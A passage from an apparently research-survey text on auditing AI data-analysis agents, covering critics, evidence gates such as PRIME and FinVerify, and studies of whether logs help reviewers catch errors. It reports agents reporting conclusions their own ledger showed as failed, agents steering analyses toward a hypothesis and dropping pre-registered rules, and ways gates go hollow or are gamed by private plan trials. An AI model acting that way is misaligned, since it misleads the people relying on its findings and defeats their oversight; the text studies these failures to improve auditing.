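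The missed refunds resemble the runs in which an agent gave up, because in both cases the problem is something the agent didn't do. Every entry in the manager's log is accurate, so a critic that looks for a faulty entry may find none. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so critics tested on it are looking for an error that is known to exist. A reviewer of the 12.3% would first have to work out whether there is one. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each run had failed, it classified 99% of them as failures, and its confidence didn't help separate failures from successes.

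### More auditable, or only more often right?

There is a good case that critics make answers more accurate but no easier to audit. An audit shouldn't depend on trusting the author, and a critic that just replies "correct" gives the reader a second author to trust. Its verdict may also depend on which model is used. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 assess the same responses, and the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned correct answers under critique appeared to be 17.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 33.3% with GPT-5.2. The choice of judge changed whether critique seemed to help or harm Claude.

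Critics can make the record worse. SAVER edits faulty steps, so if the harness keeps only the repaired reasoning, a reviewer won't know that the agent first relied on an unsupported assumption. The harness should keep the original reasoning, the objection and the revision.

Many critics, however, produce more than a verdict. SAURON's receipt for the spending report lists two amounts and their locations, so a reviewer can compare them without trusting any model. SAURON also stores the claims it rejected. Anyone can rerun Leng and colleagues' checks on the same trace and get the same result. By pointing to three doubtful steps out of several hundred, a critic may also make it practical to review an analysis that nobody would otherwise have time to review.

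The second case is convincing for critics that leave evidence a reader can check, and the first for those that leave only an opinion. A reader can tell them apart by ignoring the verdict and looking for evidence. If the critic objects that −10.957 can't be right because the total rose, the reader can confirm this from the two totals, but if it only writes "the analysis looks sound", the reader has nothing to check.

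A critic's approval is harder to audit than an objection to a particular fault, because the approval alone doesn't show what the critic checked. A critic should therefore list its checks when it approves an answer. For the manager's question, the list might include the quarter, the order of the totals and the rounding. A colleague who knows the business could then see that refunds weren't on it.

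## Quality gates that block unsupported conclusions

An agent can ignore a critic's objection, but a quality gate prevents it from releasing an answer that fails the gate's checks. Meeting the fifth condition, that something stops unsupported claims, therefore depends on how accurately the gate distinguishes them from supported ones. TS-Agent's gate determines what evidence to require from the wording of the question, so it can miss a claim that appears only in the answer. Several gates published in 2026 avoid this problem by fixing in advance which conclusions an agent may report and what each one requires.

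### Code or a model's verdict

A gate can be a program that applies fixed rules or a model that reads the answer and decides whether to release it. The program is easier to audit because anyone can rerun it on the same record, but a model can assess things that nobody knows how to program, such as whether a paragraph supports a conclusion.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, compared the two kinds of gate on answers from financial agents. They first sorted 190 wrong answers by cause. Only two were errors of arithmetic or sign. In one of these, an agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but reported a $6 million increase. In 145 cases, the agent used evidence that was missing, wrong or unsupported. Another 32 involved a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. In one of these, an agent divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%,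 when the right denominator gave 17.5%. A language model assigned the categories and no person validated them, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a gate that only repeated the arithmetic would have missed nearly all of the errors.

FinVerify therefore also checks dates, sources, units and definitions. It accepts an answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if evidence is missing. On the same financial questions, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a model acting as judge. Its advantage was largest where companies had filed their figures in a standard machine-readable format. It made the right decision in 97.0% of those cases, compared with 58.0% for the judge, which tended to reject correct answers. When the evidence was only a passage and a table, the two differed less in the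 share of accepted answers that were correct.

Even this gate relies partly on a language model, which first picks out the figures, periods and units and quotes the evidence for each. The code discards any quote that doesn't appear in the source, but the model can still attach the wrong period to a real quote. *EIO-Agents* (2026) sets a sensible rule for such mixed systems, that a model may decide only what code has left open and never overrule a fact that code has established.

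### How PRIME works

PRIME is a gate for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, illustrate it with a company that receives reports of software vulnerabilities. The company accepts a report for investigation if it has a description and meets either of two further requirements:

- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed
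- a reference to a published advisory, with a web address

Each acceptable combination of checks is an evidence route. Suppose the agent finds a description and a severity rating but no curator review. It might wrongly accept the report, or it might settle for a weaker conclusion, such as "the report has a description", when it should have looked for a published advisory.

PRIME tries to prevent both mistakes in four steps:

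1. **Commit.** A person or a model writes the possible conclusions, ranks them by strength and lists the routes to each. The runtime, a program separate from the agent, checks that these rules are well formed and records their hash. Only then can the agent check anything, so a failed check can't lead it to rewrite the rules.

2. **Gate.** The runtime records each check in a ledger as true, false or unknown. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime refuses unless the ledger completes a route to that conclusion or a stronger one.

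3. **Guide.** The runtime finds the strongest conclusion that the agent could still reach with its remaining tool calls, and tells it which checks are outstanding on the cheapest open route. The agent still chooses what to do next.

4. **Complete.** If the agent stops early, the runtime can run the outstanding checks itself. It can't make judgements that need a model or a person.

In the example, the curator review is missing, so the runtime does not accept the report and directs the agent to the published advisory. If the advisory has a web address, the agent can still accept the report.

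Formally, if *P* is the set of rules and *z* the ledger, the authorised conclusions are

Auth_*P*(*z*) = {*c* : *z* completes a route in *P* to *c* or to a stronger conclusion}

Software, rather than the agent, writes the final answer by filling fixed templates with the authorised conclusion and the checks behind it, so the agent can't add a claim of its own.

#### A rule for the sales question

The manager's question could have two possible conclusions. The weaker one is that the recorded total rose by some percentage, and the stronger one is that revenue grew by some percentage on a comparable basis. The rules might use these checks:

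| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Both totals cover the third quarter and come from the same saved table |
| B | The percentage tool ran on those totals, with last year's as the old value |
| C | Neither total includes refunded sales |
| D | The company has refund records for both years |
| E | The percentage tool ran again on totals without refunded sales |

Checks A and B would justify the weaker conclusion. The stronger one would need A, B and C, or A, B, D and E.

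After the agent gets 12.306 from the percentage tool, the ledger allows only the statement "The recorded total rose 12.3%." The agent then makes check C, which fails because this year's total includes refunds. Following the guidance, it looks up the refund records, subtracts the refunds, runs the tool again and reports that revenue grew 7.5% on a comparable basis. If the records were missing, the manager would get the weaker conclusion. The agent couldn't claim in either case that new prices caused the growth, because that claim isn't on the list.

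### What the gate guarantees

Khosravi and Huo prove three results. The first is that the rules can't depend on the evidence, and that no conclusion can reach the user unless the ledger authorises it, whatever the agent does. An auditor can confirm an answer from the rules and the ledger without rerunning the agent. The proof assumes that the runtime records results faithfully in the ledger and that the templates express only authorised conclusions.

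The second result limits how often a user can see an unjustified conclusion:

Pr(unjustified conclusion) ≤ Pr(wrong rules) + Pr(wrong observation)

The rules are wrong if they allow a conclusion that the organisation's intended standard would reject. An observation is wrong if the ledger records something false. For example, if wrong rules affect 2% of cases and wrong observations affect 3%, together they can lead to an unjustified conclusion in at most 5% of cases. The full formula also has terms for failures of the gate and the templates, but these are zero under the assumptions.

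The third result is that completion always reaches the strongest justified conclusion if the rules are correct, the checks are exact and in known places, and enough tool calls are allowed. This can take more calls than the shortest route to that conclusion. In one example, two checks would justify the middle of three conclusions, but PRIME first tries the strongest and uses three calls to establish that it can't be reached. It therefore needs five calls to reach the middle conclusion, and with a limit of three or four it ends at the weakest.

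#### Authorised conclusions can be false

The gate compares the ledger with the rules, and neither is guaranteed to match the world. If the manager's rules omitted check C and its alternative, the runtime would authorise the wrong conclusion, "Revenue grew 12.3% on a comparable basis". The proof would still be correct, and an auditor would correctly find every required check in the ledger.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a case in which an AI agent ran a study of models auditing programs, and the models audited the wrong program in 384 of the readings. Every automated gate passed, because each checked that the code was the same in all experimental conditions, and every condition showed the same wrong program.

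A conclusion can also be true without being authorised, for example if an agent correctly guesses that a report is ready for investigation. Khosravi and Huo call a conclusion premature if the agent reports it before the recorded checks justify it, even if it is true. Auditors should care about premature conclusions as well as false ones, because the record can't justify either.

### Informing an agent and enforcing rules on it

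A simpler alternative is to show the agent the rules and trust it to follow them. Khosravi and Huo tested this with SUFFICE, a benchmark they built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Their main tests use 480 of its 938 tasks, and code scores the answers against the source records. An agent earns 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points, depending on the rank of the strongest justified conclusion it reports, and nothing if none is justified. The agents below all used Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, with up to 20 tool requests.

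| Set-up | Unjustified by the source records | Premature | Average score | Reported a conclusion when one was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 | 59.0% |
| Agent shown the rules and its ledger | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 | 99.0% |
| Gate only | 0% | 0% | 30.1 | 99.0% |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 | 100% |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 | 100% |

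Showing the agent the rules and its own ledger doubled the share of tasks with an unjustified conclusion, partly because the informed agent stated conclusions much more often. A larger share of its conclusions were also unjustified, at 27% (128 of 466) compared with the roughly one in five implied by the plain agent's figures.

The information halved the rate of premature conclusions, a large improvement by the auditor's standard. Most of the plain agent's premature conclusions were true, but it hadn't done the checks to justify them. The informed agent did many more checks but sometimes disregarded the results. It reported 67 conclusions even though its ledger showed a failed check on every route to them, compared with six for the plain agent.

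The benchmark's design guarantees the zeros in the table. The gate uses the same rules as the scoring code, and its checks reproduce the same values. With no wrong rules and no wrong observations, the error bound is zero. The result shows that the software works as designed, but not how often a gate would be wrong in an organisation that had to write its own rules.

The 26.7% also isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in practice, because in 199 of the 480 tasks the researchers had set at least one requirement that the record didn't meet. Some requirements were artificial. The task behind the vulnerability example required the curator-review field to contain "True-alt", a value that no record can have. A curator had reviewed that advisory, so an agent that accepted the report on common-sense grounds would have counted as wrong. But such values account for only 51 of the 233 failed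 requirements.

Other small models also broke the rules when nothing enforced them, at rates of 17.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 19.4% for Mistral Small. The rate was only 0.4% for a smaller Qwen model, which hardly ever reported anything. Khosravi and Huo didn't run the benchmark on today's leading models, which may follow visible rules more reliably. If they do, a gate would block fewer answers, but it would still give an auditor a guarantee that doesn't depend on whether the model follows the rules on its own.

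### The cost of refusal

A gate can make an agent less useful. The agent with the gate alone scored 30.1 on average, while the informed agent without a gate scored 38.0. The gated agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the runtime allowed, even when a few more checks would have justified a stronger one. Guidance raised the score to 45.5, and completion raised it to 59.2, the highest score possible on these tasks.

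Checking an answer only after the agent finishes has a similar weakness. Khosravi and Huo calculated that the informed agent would have scored at most 43.5 even if a perfect filter had let it retry its answer without limit, because rewording an answer doesn't add checks the agent never made.

Accepting weaker conclusions also matters. When the gate accepted only the strongest conclusion for each task, the agent reported something on just 9.8% of the tasks that had a justified conclusion, and its score fell to 8.1. Similarly, if a gate released only fully comparable growth figures, a manager with missing refund records would get no answer.

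A simple script that ran the checks in a sensible order, without any model, matched PRIME's best score of 59.2, so these tasks may not need an agent. The agent was more useful when the researchers hid where each piece of evidence was and offered three candidate fields. With barely enough tool calls for the route that needed the fewest, PRIME with guidance scored 51.5, against 40.3 for a script that tried the fields in order. But with twice as many calls, the script scored 58.5 and PRIME 48.8, because the agent stopped early. For fixed checks on known fields, a script is probably the better choice, and it's easier to audit.

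### Wrong observations and wrong rules

Many requirements depend on text, such as whether a trial's entry criteria admit only adults. In a further test of 240 tasks, the model had to read such passages and record its judgements with supporting quotes. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of tasks, no better than the 4.2% for the informed agent without a gate. About one in ten of the judgements in PRIME's ledger was wrong, and the gate accepted them like any other evidence. Guidance made the problem worse because it prompted the agent to make more judgements. With the gate alone, the agent reported unjustified conclusions on 1.7% of tasks.

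The researchers asked the same model for a second judgement in a new conversation that contained only the requirement and the passage, and they accepted a judgement only if the two answers agreed. This reduced unjustified conclusions to 0.8%, while the average score fell only from 57.5 to 55.1. However, 46 of the 65 judgements it blocked were right.

Khosravi and Huo tested the problem of wrong rules on a US regulation that requires many clinical trials to publish their results by a deadline. A Qwen model turned the regulation into rules for concluding that a trial must report results, that the results are due, and that they were late. They selected one version of the rules, froze it, and applied it to 1,999 trial registrations. They then compared its conclusions with those of an independent public tracker, which is a useful reference but not a legal ruling.

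A script applying these rules reached stronger conclusions than the tracker in 70 cases, or 3.5%. In 55 of them, the trial's sponsor had filed a certification. Under the regulation, some certifications extend the deadline, but the model had left this out of the rules. As with the missed refunds, each check was right, but the rules lacked an exception that changed the answer.

Completion can make such errors more common, because it pushes towards the strongest conclusion the rules allow. On 600 of the registrations, PRIME with completion went beyond the tracker in 3.2% of cases. The informed agent never did, mainly because it stopped at weaker conclusions. An organisation with untested rules might therefore be safer without completion, though its answers would be less informative.

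### Other gates from 2026

Other systems refused claims without recorded evidence before PRIME did. When Khosravi and Huo adapted ResearchLoop and Proof-or-Stop to SUFFICE and gave them the same rules as PRIME, neither reported an unjustified conclusion. They scored 47.7 and 52.0, better than PRIME without completion. Because a competitor reimplemented both systems, the scores are weak evidence of how well the originals would have done. The results do suggest that enforcing good rules in code matters more than design details.

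#### Required files

*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) applies a gate to research papers written with AI. A person lists the files that each type of claim requires, such as records of the experimental runs. Software then checks that the files exist, have certain content or match a stored hash. Claims that fail stay on record, marked as blocked.

In a test with 16 tasks, the full system reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt. The evidence is weak because the difference between tasks was not quite significant (*p* ≈ 0.08) and an earlier experiment with 225 runs found no effect from the gate. The scoring script also counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or calculation in the workspace, so "Revenue grew because of new prices, as the sales table shows" would pass even if the table did not show why revenue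 grew. Xia and Wang acknowledge that gates like theirs can turn into paperwork if they reward documentation over critical reasoning.

#### Compulsory review

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to coding agents. An agent can't mark work as tested or finished without fresh evidence tied to the current version of the code, so a test result no longer counts once the code changes. In the sales example, this would stop an agent from reusing a growth rate calculated before the finance department corrected the table.

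Their experiment also helps separate the effect of a gate from that of a critic. In 1,800 cases with injected faults, they counted how often the process compounded a hidden failure (code that passed the visible tests but failed others). This happened 31 times with a simple loop, 14 times with an added critic and twice when the agent had to pass the critic's review to continue. The comparison covers only 24 tasks and one family of models, but it supports making a critic's serious objections binding.

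#### Proofs from tool results

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* has a stricter gate. The system translates each claim into a formal statement, and the proof checker Lean labels it verified only if a proof leads back to a recorded tool result. It also grades evidence, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise, so a speculative claim about prices couldn't become a verified one later in the analysis.

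The system answered all 120 questions about tables correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. The researchers had supplied a correct formal version of each question in advance. When a model had to write the formal version itself, 84.2% of answers were correct with Claude Sonnet and 87.5% with Claude Opus. Some of the remaining cases were ambiguous questions or abstentions, but Sonnet formalised the wrong claim in 3.3% of cases and Opus in 1.7%. Lean can't detect this kind of error. If the model translated "grew" as growth since the second quarter, the proof would be valid but would answer a different question.

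#### Checks before an action

A gate can also block good work by mistake. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this with gates that block an airline agent's actions, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, so most violations produced no error message. Four gates raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%.

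One gate made nearly all of the useful blocks. It stopped 161 cancellations, all of which were real violations. Another gate blocked 42 baggage changes, 40 of which were legitimate. Both gates were deterministic code, which made their decisions consistent but not necessarily correct. Reddy and colleagues could tell which blocks were correct only because they knew the right sequence of actions for each task. An organisation without such a reference should have people check a sample of the actions its gate blocks, as well as those it allows.

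Gates helped only where the rules could be checked against recorded information. They also need maintenance. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes stale gates, which reject good work, from hollow gates, which still run but no longer constrain anything. A hollow gate can go unnoticed for much longer than a stale one, which usually draws complaints. For instance, if the finance department moved refunds to a new column and left the old one empty, check C would always pass.

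### Open statistical analysis

The gates with the best results check conditions that are either met or not, such as whether an advisory has a web address. Statistical analysis rarely has such clear requirements. Gao and Xiao's agents measured trading volume in either dollars or shares. Both definitions were reasonable, but they gave opposite trends. A gate that required a correct regression and a significant result could have passed both conclusions.

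One response is to apply the gate to the procedure. In *CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for brain-imaging research, a model turns a question into a formal plan before it reads any outcome data. The plan specifies the effect, the groups of patients, the control variables, the alternative analyses and the success thresholds. Software stores the plan's hash, runs the analysis and decides whether the agent may report the claim as supported. The agent therefore can't fit 100 models and then choose which result to report as supported.

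Someone still has to choose good thresholds. A gate that required 90% of the alternative analyses to be significant would have passed the claim that Claude wrongly accepted in *NIBench*, where 94% were significant. The plan may also be unsuitable, since the model that writes it can make mistakes in designing the study, and the rules would then be wrong.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a statistics tool with a fixed catalogue of tested procedures and 14 defaults for details that a plan leaves open. If a method isn't in the catalogue, the tool reports that the method is unavailable instead of improvising. These rules make the analysis predictable, which helps an auditor, but they don't always make it sound. For example, the tool makes no correction for multiple tests unless the plan specifies one. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real effects,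 the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

Writing down a rule is not enough if the agent can reinterpret it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the researchers told coding agents to look for the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. With that instruction, one agent's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, and the number of its conclusions that quoted a pre-registered decision rule fell from 10 to 2. This resembles the case of the informed agent that disregarded its own ledger, and it is a good reason to have separate software apply the rule.

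Committing to a plan also protects less when a language model does the measuring. Preregistration works in a traditional experiment because the researcher hasn't collected the data yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher using a language model can run and revise the analysis immediately and as often as they like. Someone could do the same with a gated agent by trying ten plans in private and committing to the one that worked. The hash would prove that the rules came before the official run, but it wouldn't prove that nobody had already seen the results.

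*Inference after coding agents* (2026) instead lets the agent choose its analysis after seeing results. Because an agent is a program, researchers can reset it and rerun it on resampled data to see whether its choices depend on the results. The method then corrects the reported *p*-value for that selection. A gate could require the corrected value instead of a plan fixed in advance. This would suit exploratory work, where a fixed plan might prevent the agent from following up unexpected results. However, it requires many additional runs and doesn't show whether the agent measured the right quantity.

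Causal claims are the hardest for a gate to check. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) warns that an AI-assisted causal analysis can give a precise result from a respected method even though the analyst never read the documentation that states its assumptions. A gate can require the agent to state those assumptions, but usually can't test them all. In the manager's case, software could use prices and units sold to calculate how much of the revenue increase came from higher prices. But whether the new prices caused revenue to grow depends on how much customers would have bought at the old prices, which the sales table can't show. The gate should therefore release the calculation and leave the causal claim to someone who can defend the assumptions.

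## Whether reviewers find more errors with the record

Several studies bear on the sixth condition, that a reviewer can find errors with realistic effort. Model reviewers catch far more errors when they have the record. For human reviewers, the evidence that the record speeds up their work is stronger than the evidence that it helps them catch more errors, which comes from small or indirect tests.

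### Model reviewers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI scientist systems, which run experiments and write papers about them. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each project for the fault, given either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

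| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

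With only the paper, the model flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless. Adding the logs and code made them informative, but if one project in ten had a given fault, still only 22% of the model's flags would be correct. Detection may also be harder in practice, because the researchers told the model which fault to look for and inserted some of the faults by hand. They added the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each helped.

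*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. Its research agent saves every query, result and version of its code in organised checkpoints. The researchers took 50 claims from the agent's work on classifying stars, exaggerated 25 of them, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the altered ones. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the checkpoints and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so with the report alone the model must have missed most of the altered claims. The test measures how well a reviewer can spot a mismatch between a report and its record, but not whether the reviewer can tell that the recorded analysis was itself wrong.

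The organisation of the record also mattered. Model reviewers did worse with the records of two other agents. In one case, an altered report gave the coverage of some data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six reviewers noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file with the true value. In another case, all three reviewers missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was in the record but spread across several experiments.

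Model reviewers also disagree with each other and raise false alarms. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), four models read the same 20 failed runs and named the decisive event in each. Two models' choices were within five events of each other in 84 of 120 comparisons. In *YouRA* (2026), people checked 270 flags that an automated auditor had raised on AI-written papers and confirmed 75.2% of them. They confirmed 90.2% of the flags for invented methods but only 51.6% of those for non-existent citations. Neither study shows how many errors the models missed.

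### People

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, a model that answers questions about the record and can rerun analyses.

| Result | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
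|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

This is the most direct evidence that people catch more errors with a record, and the difference is large. But each group had only four people, and one group had both a better record and an AI helper. Since model reviewers did so well with the same kind of record, the helper may account for most of the difference. Without the helper, four people reading the checkpoints might have done little better than the four with the code, who found one inserted error between them. Some of the findings that didn't match an inserted error may have been real mistakes in the paper rather than false alarms.

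The participants questioned the audit agent's claims. When it reported a numerical error, one participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the objection.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing SymGen's linked numbers with 60 people. Each person checked four summaries of basketball games against the statistics, two with links from the numbers to their sources and two without. Each summary was either correct or had one wrong number, within two units of the right one. People found errors equally often with and without the links. With the links, they took about 20% less time (1.98 minutes instead of 2.50) and felt about 5% more confident. Everyone could see the statistics in both cases, so the links helped people find the evidence faster but didn't add any.

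*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found the same pattern with an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long runs did improve accuracy, from 80% to 93%, but the eight participants were answering questions about what an agent had done. Understanding a run helps a reviewer find mistakes in it, but is easier than finding them.

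*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 90 people. Participants rated ten claims about online shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). They saw the claims alone, with Python code and its output, or with a plain list of the steps and results behind each claim. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

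| Average rating | Claims alone | With code | With linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. People shown linked steps rated the wrong claims as clearly inaccurate, but the software had already found the errors and marked them in red. That result shows that people believe a correct warning, but it doesn't show whether they can find an error themselves. The results with code are more relevant because nothing pointed to the errors. Code made people much more doubtful about the wrong claims, although their average rating was near zero, which means they were unsure. The experiment measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they would accept or reject them.

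### Long records

A long record often contains the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. A reviewer who read the whole record would therefore have a good chance of noticing a problem, but few people could read that much. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes single runs of more than 400,000 tokens, which is roughly 300,000 words, or 20 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

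Suppose the manager's log in the sales example has three entries: the two totals, the percentage and the released answer. At half a minute per entry, a colleague can check the log in a minute and a half. This saves almost no time, because recomputing 12.3% from the table is just as quick.

Now suppose the manager wants growth broken down by region and product, and the log has 300 entries. Checking them all would take two and a half hours. The log is much more valuable here, since repeating the whole analysis could take days, but a busy colleague is also much more likely to skip the check. If one of the entries is wrong, the colleague's options look like this:

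| What the colleague reads | Time | Chance of reading the wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 entries | 150 minutes | 100% |
| A random sample of 30 | 15 minutes | 10% |
| The 12 entries behind one claim | 6 minutes | 100% if it is one of the 12, otherwise 0% |

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single mistake. Even if five of the 300 entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. Sampling is better for estimating an agent's overall error rate, but even if all 30 sampled entries were correct, more than 20 of the 300 could still be wrong.

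Following links back from a claim is much more efficient than reading the whole record, which is the main argument for graphs such as VeriGraph's and LEDGER's. But it misses discarded analyses, and a reviewer can still read an entry without noticing what is wrong with it. A sensible compromise is to read every entry behind the most important claims, search the rest for other attempts to calculate the same figures, and sample what remains.

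Checklists can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. Gritta and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about what an agent should have done in each task, such as whether it used a code tool to add up scores. A model then read the whole run and answered them. Across three agents and 133 questions, its answers matched human labels 94% to 99% of the time. However, an agent can follow a good procedure and still be wrong. On one task, GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but gave the wrong answer because of a reasoning error.

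Another approach is to divide the record among several reviewers. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into a graph of small steps and sends each step to a program, a model or a person. The researchers tested this with 15 doctoral students in computer science and ten school mathematics problems. The F1 score was 0.77 when only people did the auditing and 0.89 with the graph and a mixture of auditors. The score fell to 0.40 when the reasoning was split at random or into fixed lengths, although those versions may also have used different auditors. Ten easy problems are too few for firm conclusions. Every reviewer also saw some of the reasoning, so the study doesn't measure how much a record helps.

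### The skill to read it

A reviewer also has to understand the record. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) studied how data analysts checked analyses made by an AI system. The analysts needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to follow how the system had grouped the data. They also relied on quick sanity checks, which work best for large errors. A colleague who knows the business would probably question growth of 123%, but both 12.3% and the correct 7.5% look plausible.

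Some errors are hard to see in code because they consist of a missing line. One wrong claim in Law and colleagues' experiment was about visitors aged 45 to 70, but the code never selected that age group. Of the 30 people who saw code, 16 had no coding experience or were beginners. One participant concluded that the claims were accurate because they "mostly matched the code outputs".

Replacing code with plain steps seems to help people follow an analysis, but not consistently. In Law and colleagues' first experiment, where every claim was correct, people with linked steps rated their understanding at 2.40, compared with 1.47 for people with code. In the second, the ratings were 1.77 and 1.90, not a significant difference. Some participants said they understood the steps but couldn't see why the system had made such obvious mistakes.

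Reviewers need to know the subject as much as the code. In one of DiscoveryAgent's biology projects, the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes related by duplication. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it counted all genes starting with "CD" as paralogs of one another. The code ran correctly, but the mistake undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit of the record found the mistake, but a programmer with no knowledge of genetics could easily have missed it when reading the same line.

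### Trusting a tidy record

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A record could encourage overreliance if people treat its existence as proof that the answer is right and don't open it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of 16 participants said they double-check AI calculations by hand, but people's actual behavior when an answer comes with supporting material is less reassuring.

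In Law and colleagues' study, participants who saw code rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 on the same scale, although four of its ten claims were wrong. Those who saw no explanation rated it 1.37. That difference could be due to chance, but code didn't make people as wary as they should have been. Superficial features can also increase trust. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of a system's evidence at 4.75 out of 5, and one said that evidence containing words from the question and answer "feels more trustworthy". In the same way, a log entry about revenue could make the claim about new prices seem supported when it isn't.

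Research on written explanations suggests the same. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people evaluating tutors' responses, found that seeing an AI system's written reasoning made them more willing to accept its correct suggestions but less likely to reject its wrong ones. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had a relevant fact that the AI system lacked. Seeing its reasoning made them trust it more and use their own knowledge less. Reviewers who respond this way could overlook errors such as the missed refunds. Reasoning is more persuasive than a list of tool calls, though, so a plain log may have a weaker effect.

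#### What reduces it

The best-supported remedy is to show people evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the facts in AI-generated sentences. Showing them only search results and selected evidence avoided overreliance, but adding the AI system's verdict and confidence caused it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers to difficult questions helped people on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong. Having people work on parts of a question without seeing the model's answer removed this imbalance, but also removed most of the benefit.

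The manager's colleague could therefore look at the two totals, calculate the growth, and say whether the totals are comparable before seeing the agent's 12.3%. This takes a little longer, but it gives the colleague a reason to think about refunds.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are reading at all. Huang and colleagues note that most steps in a model's reasoning are correct. If 85% are, a reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 85% of the time. They propose mixing in steps with known errors, some obvious and some subtle. If a careful reviewer catches 70% of such errors, they would miss all of a set of five only 0.2% of the time, while someone who approves everything would always miss all five.

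### Which systems people have tested

Few of the systems described so far have evidence that their records help reviewers.

| System | Evidence about review |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | Eight people, and model reviewers, looked for inserted errors |
| SymGen | Sixty people looked for wrong numbers |
| Law and colleagues' linked steps | Ninety people in each of two experiments rated claims |
| TRUST | Fifteen people audited reasoning, with no comparison group that lacked it |
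| LEDGER | Two case studies |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | A demonstration |
| VeriGraph | Grounding Rates scored by a model |
| SAURON | A model critic's verdicts compared with human labels |
| PRIME | Conclusions scored by code |
| TS-Agent | Accuracy of answers only |

The systems with the most complete combination of tools, logs and checks are mostly in the lower half of the table.

### An experiment that would settle the question

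A good experiment would separate the effect of the record from that of an AI assistant. Every reviewer would receive the agent's answer, the source data and the same time limit. A third of them would get nothing else, a third would also get the code, and a third would get the code and the full log. Half of each group would have an AI assistant, which could see only what its reviewer could see.

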